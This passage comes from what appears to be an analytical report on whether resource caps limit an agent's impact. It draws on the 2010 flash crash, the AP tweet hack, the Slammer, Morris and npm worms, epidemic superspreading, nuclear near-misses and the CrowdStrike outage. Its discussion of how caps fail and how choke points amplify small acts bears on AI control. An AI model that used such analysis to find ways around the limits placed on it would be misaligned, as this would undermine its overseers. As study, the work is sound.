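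The square-root law gives a ceiling f(B) that falls as the budget falls. The gain is not finite, because an order a hundred times smaller still has a tenth of the effect, which is ten times as much per dollar. Finite gain is therefore sufficient for a cap to work, but not necessary. Caps are still less effective than they look, because cutting a trader's budget by 99 percent reduces the effect by only 90 percent, and a hundred traders who each stay within that smaller budget could together have the full effect if they all sold at once.

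Moving a price far is very expensive under this law. With c at 0.7, moving it by one typical day's change would take an order of about two days' trading volume. Nobody has tested the law on orders that large, but the figure shows how much a spending cap can limit an agent that can affect the price only by buying and selling.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the joint inquiry by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, into the crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, with investors worried about Greece's debts, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 percent. They fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

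The inquiry traced the fall to an order that a large investor placed at 2:32 pm. According to Mother Jones (2010), which quotes the report, the investor was Waddell & Reed, and it set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index. The program was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

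The order was about 1.3 percent of the contracts traded that day. With c at 0.7 and σ at 2 percent, the square-root law predicts a fall of about 0.16 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the actual fall. Other investors were selling too, so the order probably didn't cause the entire fall, but the law clearly failed to describe that afternoon's price movement.

One reason is that the program responded to volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold contracts for only seconds or minutes, bought from the program and resold quickly, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading.

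*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records that identify the accounts behind each trade. It concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower traders for the few remaining buyers. These firms never held more than a few thousand contracts net, far too few to absorb the order.

The regulators' report describes an earlier sale of similar size by the same investor, who used people as well as programs, took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program sold that many in 20 minutes. A cap on the rate of selling would have distinguished the two sales, but a cap on money would not. This matches the mathematical result that a limit on total input may need to be combined with a limit on how fast the input arrives.

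In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. A cancelled order costs almost nothing, so a cap on spending would hardly have restricted this tactic.

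### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took control of the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the S&P 500 fell by almost 1 percent, which reduced the value of its companies by about $136 billion. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

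Posting the message cost nothing. By the square-root law, a trader would have had to sell an enormous amount to cause the same fall. The hackers instead relied on readers who trusted the agency and on trading programs that scanned the news and treated the agency as reliable. They did need access to the account, and the agency said that staff had received a convincing phishing email, designed to trick people into revealing passwords, less than an hour earlier. Getting access therefore also took few resources, and a cap tight enough to prevent it would have to rule out sending email.

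This is the closest real case to the bank message, and it refutes the strict claim for an agent that can publish under a trusted name. But the size of the effect depends on how one measures it. The $136 billion was a change in prices, and most shareholders who did nothing were about as wealthy at the end of the hour as at the start. People who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. Something similar happened in 2010, when exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

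A blackout is harder to reverse. Power came back within about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain, but that did not make up for the lost working day or undo the harm to people who depended on electrical medical equipment. A price can return to its old level as soon as people learn that a rumour was false, whereas restarting a grid means starting power stations and reconnecting customers step by step. If the rumour had been about a bank, the price might not have recovered either, because depositors who withdraw their money can make the rumour true.

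### Triggers that came to nothing

Official inquiries held after disasters can establish that a small event was followed by a huge loss and explain the steps in between, but nobody sets up an inquiry when a power line touches a tree without causing an outage. Dobson and colleagues note that transmission lines can often trip without any customer losing power.

The 2003 and 2025 inquiries therefore can't show whether such a fault leads to a large blackout one time in ten or one in a million, but some cases include harmless occasions for comparison. The 2010 report found two sales of equal or larger size in the previous twelve months, and neither caused such a crash. In November 2006, according to *Cascading Failures* by Hines, O'Hara and colleagues, German operators switched off a pair of lines over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, and within half an hour about 15 million customers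 across Europe lost power. Operators had switched off lines there for ships before without trouble. Slides on the Spanish panel's factual report, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), show that renewable output that day followed the usual spring pattern. These comparisons suggest that the same act can be harmless on most days and disastrous on a few, but two or three earlier occasions are not enough to estimate how often it is disastrous.

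The size of a trigger depends on where investigators start the chain of events. In the minute before the Granada trip, according to the trade publication Enlit World, Spain lost 208 MW of small wind and solar plants, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, for unknown reasons. Starting there would make the trigger larger than 355 MW, and starting from one faulty setting would make it smaller. The panel also had trouble getting data from Spanish companies. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that missing fault records prevented it from explaining why some plants disconnected.

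For an agent that chooses when to act, the average rate matters less than whether anyone can recognize the dangerous days in advance. Before the 2003 blackout, the overgrown trees and failed alarms were visible to anyone who checked, and on 6 May 2010 traders could see that buyers were becoming scarce. On the morning of 28 April 2025, however, the Iberian grid's operators judged it secure. An outsider with a small budget would probably have struggled to recognize the danger unless they already knew the power plants' protection settings.

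## Measured spread of computer worms and infectious disease

An outsider who could not tell which day was dangerous for the Iberian grid would have had to guess. A worm or pathogen can spread with less accurate targeting, because each copy can try another target using its host's resources.

Suppose that making and sending one copy uses c units of some resource, and that N hosts each send m copies. The outbreak then uses c + N × m × c in total, but a cap on the releaser covers only the first c. N depends on how many hosts are susceptible and how easily the worm or pathogen spreads between them, not on the releaser's budget.

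### Slammer

Early on 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) began to infect machines running Microsoft database software. Researchers named it Sapphire, but it is better known as Slammer. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its course from traffic recorded on many networks, including one that was otherwise unused.

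In the first minute of the Slammer worm's spread, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, it would have grown from one to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. The worm took longer because it clogged the networks it travelled through, but it still reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses, a lower bound because their monitors could not detect every infected machine.

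At its peak the worm sent 55 million probes a second, each a 404-byte packet, so other people's infected machines were sending about 22 gigabytes a second. An agent whose data allowance covers one short email could have sent the first packet.

Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything, but it overloaded networks and stalled databases, which led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections.

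The Code Red worm of July 2001 infected more machines than Slammer, some 359,000, although its infections doubled only about every 37 minutes, roughly 260 times more slowly. The number of machines with the flaw each worm used limited how far it spread.

Slammer exploited a flaw that had been public for six months, and Microsoft had a patch ready before announcing the flaw. Whoever released the worm therefore did not have to discover it, and the victims could have patched it beforehand. Many sites began to filter the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but, as Moore and colleagues found, did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003), many operators then shut their machines down, installed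 the patch and reconnected with few ill effects.

This case refutes the strict claim about resource caps for an agent that can send one packet to a network full of unpatched machines. It also leaves little hope that people will interrupt the effect in time. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

### A worm that outran its author

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and meant the worm to use little computing time and attract no attention. But he underestimated how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the copies piled up until many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

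Morris could not stop the worm a few hours after releasing it, even though he had written it. When he realized what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the route and the message arrived too late to help.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that nobody had officially counted the infected computers. The press figure of 6,000 reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole Internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The low end of that loss estimate looks too low, since two government laboratories alone estimated their combined losses at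 $172,500, mostly in staff time.

Programmers at Berkeley posted patches by late Thursday night, about a day after the first reports, and most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from news of the patches.

Caps on search are supposed to help most with agents that mean no harm. Morris did not intend a disaster, but he misjudged how fast his worm would copy itself, and the error disrupted other people's machines.

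### The npm worm and its returns

Most modern software contains packages of code that other people wrote. JavaScript programmers download them from a public registry called npm, and a popular package can end up in thousands of projects. In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud began stealing developers' login credentials and using them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages.

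GitHub, which runs the npm registry, could intervene in a way that nobody could with Slammer, because every copy of the worm had to pass through the registry. *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September and interrupted its spread by removing the compromised packages and blocking uploads that contained known traces of it.

TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 attackers using code related to the Shai-Hulud worm published 639 infected versions of 323 packages within an hour. The same month, the group behind the worm posted its source code publicly. The posting soon came down, but researchers believe others had already copied the code. IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* (2026) describes a later variant that hit 444 packages, which the security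 firm Aikido says had more than two billion combined downloads a month. That figure measures exposure, not how many people installed an infected version, a number that TechRadar notes was unknown for the May wave.

*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, Aikido found four new package releases containing a worm payload it had already documented. No improvement to the worm had been necessary for it to get into packages again.

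GitHub (2026) has since tried to slow such worms down. By default, its tool for proposing software updates now waits until a new release is at least three days old, except for security fixes. A worm that relies on people adopting its copies within hours must now go undetected for three days first. It will take some time to find out whether the change reduces the number of infections.

### Most introductions die out

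Computer worms that fail to spread rarely leave a record. Infections that fail to spread are better documented, because health officials trace the contacts of known patients and so also find patients who infected nobody.

Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, analysed records of eight diseases that pass directly between people. They found that the reproduction number R, the usual summary of how a disease spreads, often obscures large differences in how many people each case infects. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, they estimated that 73 percent of cases were barely infectious, while 6 percent could each be expected to infect more than eight others.

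The dispersion parameter, k, measures how unevenly infected people spread a disease. The smaller k is, the more of the transmission comes from a few people. For SARS in Singapore, k was about 0.16. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k for COVID-19 at around 0.1, which would mean that about 10 percent of infected people caused 80 percent of the transmission. This estimate is weaker evidence than the Singapore data because it came from early case counts by country, not from tracing individuals. Later estimates vary a lot. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a systematic review in which 21 of 26 studies found marked superspreading, with 1 to 38 percent of people causing 80 percent of infections.

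A chain of infection dies out if every chain started by the first patient's contacts dies out. This gives an equation for the probability q that a single introduction comes to nothing:

q = (1 + R(1 − q) / k)^(−k)

The answer is the smallest q that satisfies it. The table gives this value for R = 2, with a Poisson distribution (the case in which everyone is equally infectious) for comparison.

| Variation between cases | Cases that infect nobody | One introduction dies out | Ten introductions all die out |
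|---|---|---|---|
| None (Poisson) | 14% | 20% | 1 in 8 million |
| k = 0.16 | 66% | 84% | 17% |
| k = 0.1 | 74% | 89% | 31% |

All three rows have the same R, so an epidemic that got going would be the same size in each. In a town of 100,000 people who mix freely, have no immunity and do nothing to protect themselves, an epidemic with R = 2 ends up infecting about 80,000. With k = 0.16, the introductions that die out infect about two people on average, counting the first. Almost no introductions end between these two sizes, so the average of roughly 13,000 cases per introduction is far from either outcome.

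The number of introductions again affects the probability of an epidemic but not its size. With k = 0.16, one infected traveller starts an epidemic 16 percent of the time, two travellers 30 percent and ten travellers 83 percent. When the probability is small, halving the number of introductions nearly halves it. Limiting introductions therefore helps more than it would under the Poisson model, where a single introduction already starts an epidemic four times out of five.

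Uneven transmission also increases the risk below the threshold. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can occur even when R is below one. At R = 0.9, a k of 0.1 leaves the average outbreak at 10 cases but raises the standard deviation from 30 to about 95, and a few introductions account for most of the cases.

Superspreading can also help to end an outbreak, but only in some diseases. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that people who spread a disease widely because they have many contacts also tend to catch it early, so the outbreak slows once they have recovered. It gives the recent mpox outbreak as an example. When superspreaders are instead more infectious for biological reasons, they are no more likely than anyone else to catch the disease early, so new ones keep appearing throughout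 the epidemic.

The SARS epidemic of 2003 ended without a vaccine, after about 8,100 known cases worldwide. Hospitals isolated patients, officials quarantined their contacts, and people in affected cities avoided crowds. This worked partly because patients were most infectious when they were already visibly ill. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues showed in their models that measures aimed at the most infectious individuals do better than the same effort spread over the whole population, but it is difficult to recognize those individuals in time.

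### The escape at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease affects cattle, pigs and sheep and spreads very easily between them. On 3 August 2007 British vets confirmed it on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from a site at Pirbright where a government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer worked with the virus. Scientists had isolated the strain during an epidemic in 1967, and laboratories had kept it ever since.

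Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that vehicles from building work had then carried contaminated mud off the site. Nobody knows how much virus got out, but it was certainly far too little for anyone to notice.

Eight farms became infected. Iain Anderson's 2008 government review put the cost at £47 million for the government and £100 million for the livestock industry, or about £18 million per infected farm. Little of that came from sick animals. Most came from the response, because other countries stopped buying British meat and farmers could not move their livestock to market.

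Officials banned the movement of livestock on the day of the first confirmation, and vets killed the animals on infected farms. Because no new cases had been reported, the authorities believed by early September that they had stamped out the disease. Days later it turned up again about ten miles away. Eleanor Cottam and colleagues (2008) compared the complete genomes of virus samples from the farms and inferred that the second group of infections descended from the first, through premises where nobody had noticed the disease.

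By comparison, Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic infected more than 2,000 farms, led to the slaughter of over six million animals and cost more than £8 billion, over fifty times as much. It probably also began small, with infected meat in pig feed on a single farm. By the time vets confirmed the first case, the virus had reached at least 57 farms, and a national ban on moving livestock took another three days. Another difference was that in 2001 the virus got into sheep, which show few symptoms and were passing through markets in large numbers. Nothing suggests that the amount of virus released explains the difference in cost.

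### Can the threshold disappear?

A guarantee for copying processes depends on keeping R below 1. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani argued in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* that in some networks R does not fall below 1, however weak the infection. They wanted to explain why computer viruses lingered for months at low levels even though antivirus software was available within days or weeks.

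In their model a node can recover and catch the infection again. The spreading rate λ is how many times, on average, an infected node passes the infection along one of its links before it recovers. An infection persists if λ is above

average number of links / average of (number of links)².

The square appears because a node with many links is more likely to catch the infection and also passes it to more others. If 100,000 computers have 10 links each, the threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent. If 1,000 of them instead have 500 links each and the rest have 5, the average is still about 10, but the average of the squares is about 2,525, and the threshold falls to 0.4 percent.

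In a scale-free network, the number of links per node follows a power law. For the exponents Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani considered, the average of the square of that number grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold for an infection to persist shrinks to zero. This would be a problem for anyone relying on a cap, since even a very weak infection could persist.

The paper's formula predicts that slow-spreading infections stay rare, which is less alarming than its headline result. In the simulated network, which has about six links per node, the share of nodes infected at any time is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. That share is about 0.25% at λ = 0.05 and about one node in nine million at λ = 0.02. An infection that rare dies out in any smaller network.

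Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in 2002 that finite networks do have a threshold, though it can be very low. Víctor Eguíluz and Konstantin Klemm found the same year that scale-free networks with a lot of local clustering, where a node's neighbours are linked to one another, can have a substantial threshold. But Shirshendu Chatterjee and Rick Durrett proved in 2009 that the threshold also vanishes for steeper power laws, where the formula above predicts a positive value. Claudio Castellano and Pastor-Satorras explained in 2010 that the largest hub and its neighbours can sustain the infection on their own by reinfecting one another. If recovery brings lasting immunity, they can't reinfect one another, and the threshold for steeper power laws is positive.

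It is also unclear how many real networks fit the scale-free assumption. Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks in 2019 and found strong evidence of scale-free structure in only 4 percent. People with hundreds of contacts also have less time for each one, which weakens the effect of squaring the number of contacts. The infinite network with no threshold is a mathematical limit, but in real networks a few very well-connected nodes can still put the threshold far below what the average number of links suggests, and outsiders often know only the average.

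### Where code and disease differ

The mathematics of R applies to both, but several things that decide how an outbreak ends do not carry over.

The most obvious difference between worms and diseases is time. Foot-and-mouth disease takes days to show symptoms in a newly infected animal, and a movement ban on the day of confirmation was early enough to matter. An equally prompt ban on the Slammer worm's traffic came after it had already infected most vulnerable computers. People can stop an outbreak only if they can notice and react in much less time than it takes to double, and for code their reaction can be hundreds of times too slow.

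Distance protects animals and people more than it protects computers. Slammer picked addresses at random, so it was as likely to probe a machine in Seoul as one in the next room. Infected machines also vary much less than SARS patients in how much they spread infection. The fastest one that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 probes a second, against an average of about 4,000. A fast worm is therefore less likely than SARS to die out by chance after it is introduced.

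Some of the differences favour people defending computers. A patch protects completely against the flaw it fixes, people can copy it as easily as the worm copies itself, and if enough machines have it before the worm arrives, R never rises above 1. A registry can also delete every infected package it knows about, while health services have no comparable way to remove a virus.

Deleting copies of a worm may not eradicate it, however, because a single saved file is enough to restart its spread. Pathogens normally need living hosts to persist, but they can also survive in freezers, as the return of a 1967 foot-and-mouth strain in 2007 showed. Many laws on dangerous pathogens therefore control possession of any quantity.

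Contact tracing gives something close to the true frequency of large outbreaks, because it also counts the chains of infection that stopped after one or two people. No such count exists for worms, so we can't infer from Slammer and the Morris worm whether one in two released worms spreads as they did, or one in a thousand.

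## Single decisions and choke points: historical comparisons

A worm or virus turns a small act into a large effect by copying itself. A single decision can have a large effect without copying if it is made at a choke point, which is a single person, component or route on which a large system depends. Measuring the impact of such a decision requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can check that estimate for a one-off event.

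### Three decisions that used almost no resources

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computer reported that five missiles were on their way. Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The National Park Service article *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the popular view that he prevented a mistaken retaliatory strike that could have started a large-scale nuclear war.

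Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear arsenal, disputes this on his website, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022). He argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so nobody would have launched missiles before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The computer also automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, and at least three levels above Petrov's would have assessed it. At most, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible.

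Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, took the opposite view. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders who heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig praises Petrov's judgment and accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, Petrov's call probably had little effect.

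The second case is from the Cuban missile crisis. According to the National Security Archive (2022), American forces pursued the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. When it surfaced on the night of 27 October 1962 to charge its batteries, planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights and fired past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and nobody passed the torpedo order on to the officer in charge of the weapon.

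This version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and gave his account in 2012. None of the officers who later confirmed the order had seen the exchange on the tower. In his only public account, from 1997, Arkhipov left out his own role. According to Peace News, three officers who were aboard agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. Peace News also reports that he needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. Historians therefore can't tell how much depended on Arkhipov's few words, and they can only guess whether one nuclear torpedo would have led to a wider war.

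Günter Schabowski, a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party, read out a new decree on foreign travel at a press conference on 9 November 1989. The government meant the decree to take effect the next day, and travellers would still have needed visas. The Conversation reports that a journalist asked when it applied and Schabowski answered "from now, immediately". According to World History Commons, Reuters then wrongly reported that East Germans could leave by any crossing, and West German television reported that the Berlin Wall was opening. Huge crowds went to the Wall, and border guards, who had no orders for this, opened the gates.

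Sarotte (2015), in *The Collapse*, argues that nobody had planned the opening of the Berlin Wall, either in the East German government or in superpower negotiations. Origins' review of her book, *…And the Walls Came Tumbling Down*, adds that that night's events "did not come from nowhere". Mass protests and emigration had already weakened the government. In HuffPost's *A Slip of the Tongue on the Night the Berlin Wall Fell*, Schabowski describes the decree as a tactical move to relieve this pressure. Without his mistake, East Germans would probably have been queuing for visas the next morning. The mistake made the opening happen sooner and took it out of the government's control, but it is less certain whether it changed much else.

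Other people's actions mattered as well as Schabowski's. Daniel Johnson, a journalist who asked him what would happen to the Wall, later wrote that Schabowski could have explained that it was not opening that night (quoted in Air Mail, 2019). The guards could also have kept the gates shut. If several people could each have prevented an outcome, each of them was decisive, so adding up their impacts would count the same event several times.

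### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

To estimate what would have happened otherwise, researchers need many similar cases in which chance decided the outcome. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) uses attempts to kill national leaders. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before the explosion of a bomb that would probably have killed him. He left early to catch a train because bad weather had ruled out flying back to Berlin.

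Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives for assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. Jones and Olken compared countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived. Before the attack, the two groups were similar on seven of eight measures, including democracy, war and the leader's age. The exception was population, which was smaller where the leader died.

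The table shows the difference in percentage points between successful and failed attempts, with an approximate 95 percent range calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Net movement towards democracy, from the year before to the year after | +13 (2 to 24) | −1 (−17 to +15) |
| Share of later changes of leader that were lawful, over 20 years | +19 (2 to 36) | +3 (−5 to +12) |

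Killing an autocrat therefore made a change to democracy more likely, although the estimate is imprecise. The data only weakly support the conclusion that autocrats matter more, because the range for democrats is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for autocrats. The two estimates in the first row differ by 14 points, with a standard error of about 10.

A stricter comparison uses only failed attempts that wounded the leader. The estimate for autocrats barely changes, at 12 points, but it is no longer significant in one of the two statistical tests. The effect also fades, from 19 points after ten years to 2 points (standard error 9) after twenty.

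The figures compare successful attempts with failed ones, so they don't measure the expected effect of making an attempt. Attempts usually fail, and failure seems to push autocracies slightly away from democracy. Jones and Olken calculate that an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by only about 3 percentage points on average. This part of their analysis is weaker because attackers do not choose countries at random. For instance, attempts are about twice as common in wartime. An assassin can therefore change a country's history but can't count on changing it in the intended direction.

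Groups did not succeed more often than lone attackers. Among attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, lone attackers killed the leader 29 percent of the time and groups 26 percent. It is therefore not clear that limiting the number of participants would have reduced the effect.

Jones and Olken found no sign that the outcome of an assassination attempt affects whether a new war starts. They write that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. His murder is not in their data because he was the heir, not the ruler, and an average over other countries can't show what would have happened in that crisis.

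### Leaders who died of natural causes

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares economic growth in the five years before and the five years after each of 57 deaths of leaders in office from illness or an accident between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, and past growth did not predict them.

The leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, but the variance of the change in growth around them was 31 percent larger than normal. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16 percent richer. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death in 1986.

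The estimated effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 points, and undetectable for democratic leaders. It was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Parties and legislatures seem to limit how far one person's decisions or death can move a country, much as a low gain limits how far a small input can move a machine.

An outsider might still be unable to use the choke point. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Leaders in general seem to matter, but it is hard to tell which ones are good for growth, so an agent that wanted to help or harm a country's economy by changing its leader would often be guessing.

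### One vote

A vote is a small act with a tiny chance of deciding something large. In the earlier example of a million voters leaning 51 to 49, a tie was almost impossible, but that was assuming the lean was known exactly. If the final share is equally likely to be anything from 48 to 52 percent, there are about 40,000 possible totals. One of them is a tie, so the chance of a tie is about one in 40,000.

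Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, made a more careful version of this calculation a week before the 2008 US presidential election. Presidents win by collecting the electoral votes of states, so a single vote decides the result only if the vote in that voter's state is tied and the state is necessary for a majority of electoral votes. Using forecasts for every state, they estimated the chance of both at about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and one in 60 million on average across the country.

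In a 2016 rerun, the forecaster pakremp gave New Hampshire about a 4 percent chance of being necessary for an Electoral College win and, if it was, a one in 40,000 chance of a tied vote in the state. Multiplying the two gives about a one in a million chance that a single vote there would decide the election.

Suppose one candidate would be better than the other by $100 for each of 300 million Americans. The total difference is $30 billion, so a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that this value stays large as electorates grow. If the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak, the chance of being decisive in a single-level election whose result is open can't be much lower than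 one divided by the number of voters. The total difference grows in proportion to the electorate, which offsets the shrinking chance. The $500 assumes that the voter has picked the better candidate, and a voter who picks no better than a coin flip has an expected effect of zero.

Elections limit a voter's impact by limiting a resource, since each person gets only one vote. Someone who controlled a hundred votes would have about a hundred times the chance of deciding the result. This limit works because the rules count every vote equally, but it does not restrict people who influence an election in other ways.

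Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by an official margin of 537 votes out of almost six million. The elections supervisor of Palm Beach County had spread the presidential candidates over two facing pages so that she could print the names in larger type for older voters. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in 2001 that this layout led more than 2,000 people to vote for a minor candidate when they meant to vote for Al Gore. A clearer layout would have cost about the same. The layout could affect the result only because the margin was so small.

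### One faulty file

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that runs in the core of Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a small update file to its customers' computers. The file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

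CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. This estimate is rough, comes from a firm that sells insurance against such outages, and leaves out smaller companies and other countries.

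The counterfactual is much clearer here than for Petrov or Schabowski, because some computers did not receive the file. Apple and Linux computers kept working, and so did Windows machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes.

Repairing the damage took far more work than causing it. On many machines, someone had to restart Windows in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes to repair, the total was about two million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person.

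The effect was so large because millions of computers ran the same program and accepted the same updates automatically. If a thousand companies each supplied a different program to 8,500 computers, and each company made mistakes as often as CrowdStrike, the average number of crashed computers per year would be the same. But the crashes would come in a thousand small batches, and a technician whose machines were working could help a neighbour.

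For an agent that intends harm, uniform software makes a bigger difference. If 8.5 million machines are split evenly among a thousand different programs, one malicious update reaches 8,500 of them, and reaching them all takes a thousand separate break-ins. If they all run the same program, one break-in is enough. A cap of one action would therefore limit the damage a thousand times more tightly in the first case than in the second.

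Uniformity also makes repair easier, because people have to write a fix only once. GitHub could remove the infected npm packages because every copy of the worm passed through one registry. A choke point therefore lets whoever controls it have large effects, helpful or harmful, with little effort.

### Critical junctures and structure

Historians and political scientists have long disagreed about how much single decisions matter. Jones and Olken's study of growth describes the extremes of this debate. Tolstoy regarded famous leaders as labels that people attach to events beyond anyone's control, and Marx thought leaders could only choose among options that history had already set. Thomas Carlyle thought a few great individuals largely determined the course of events.

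Political scientists now often discuss the question in terms of critical junctures, which Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined in 2007 as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome. Institutions and habits usually leave little room for choice, but during a juncture these constraints loosen, and a decision can set a course that lasts for decades.

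"The Study of Critical Junctures" (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) proposes two measures of how critical a juncture is. One is how much the probability of the outcome changes during the juncture. The other is the duration of the effects divided by the duration of the juncture, so a one-year crisis whose settlement lasts fifty years scores 50. The paper also argues that a juncture need not end in change, and that researchers should study near misses, when change was possible but did not happen.

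Dan Slater and Erica Simmons replied in 2010 that this puts too much weight on the moment of choice. Conditions before a juncture can shape what the choices lead to, so two countries may go through the same crisis with different results because their earlier conditions differed. Someone who studies only the crisis would then credit the decision with effects that came largely from those earlier conditions.

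How much a single decision matters often depends on the outcome being considered. On the morning of 9 November 1989, the chance that crowds would pass freely through the Berlin Wall by midnight was close to zero, yet they did, so the evening was a critical juncture for that outcome. The chance that East Germans could travel west by the end of the year was already high, and Schabowski's announcement changed it little. Jones and Olken's results on economic growth fit an intermediate view, which they associate with the sociologist Max Weber, that individuals matter most where institutions are weak.

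Neither view gives much support for resource caps. If single decisions matter, a person can change history by saying one sentence, which takes almost no resources. If structure matters more, a single act usually has little impact because another trigger would soon have had the same effect. In that case, though, circumstances rather than the agent's budget limit the act's impact.

### Which decisions people remember

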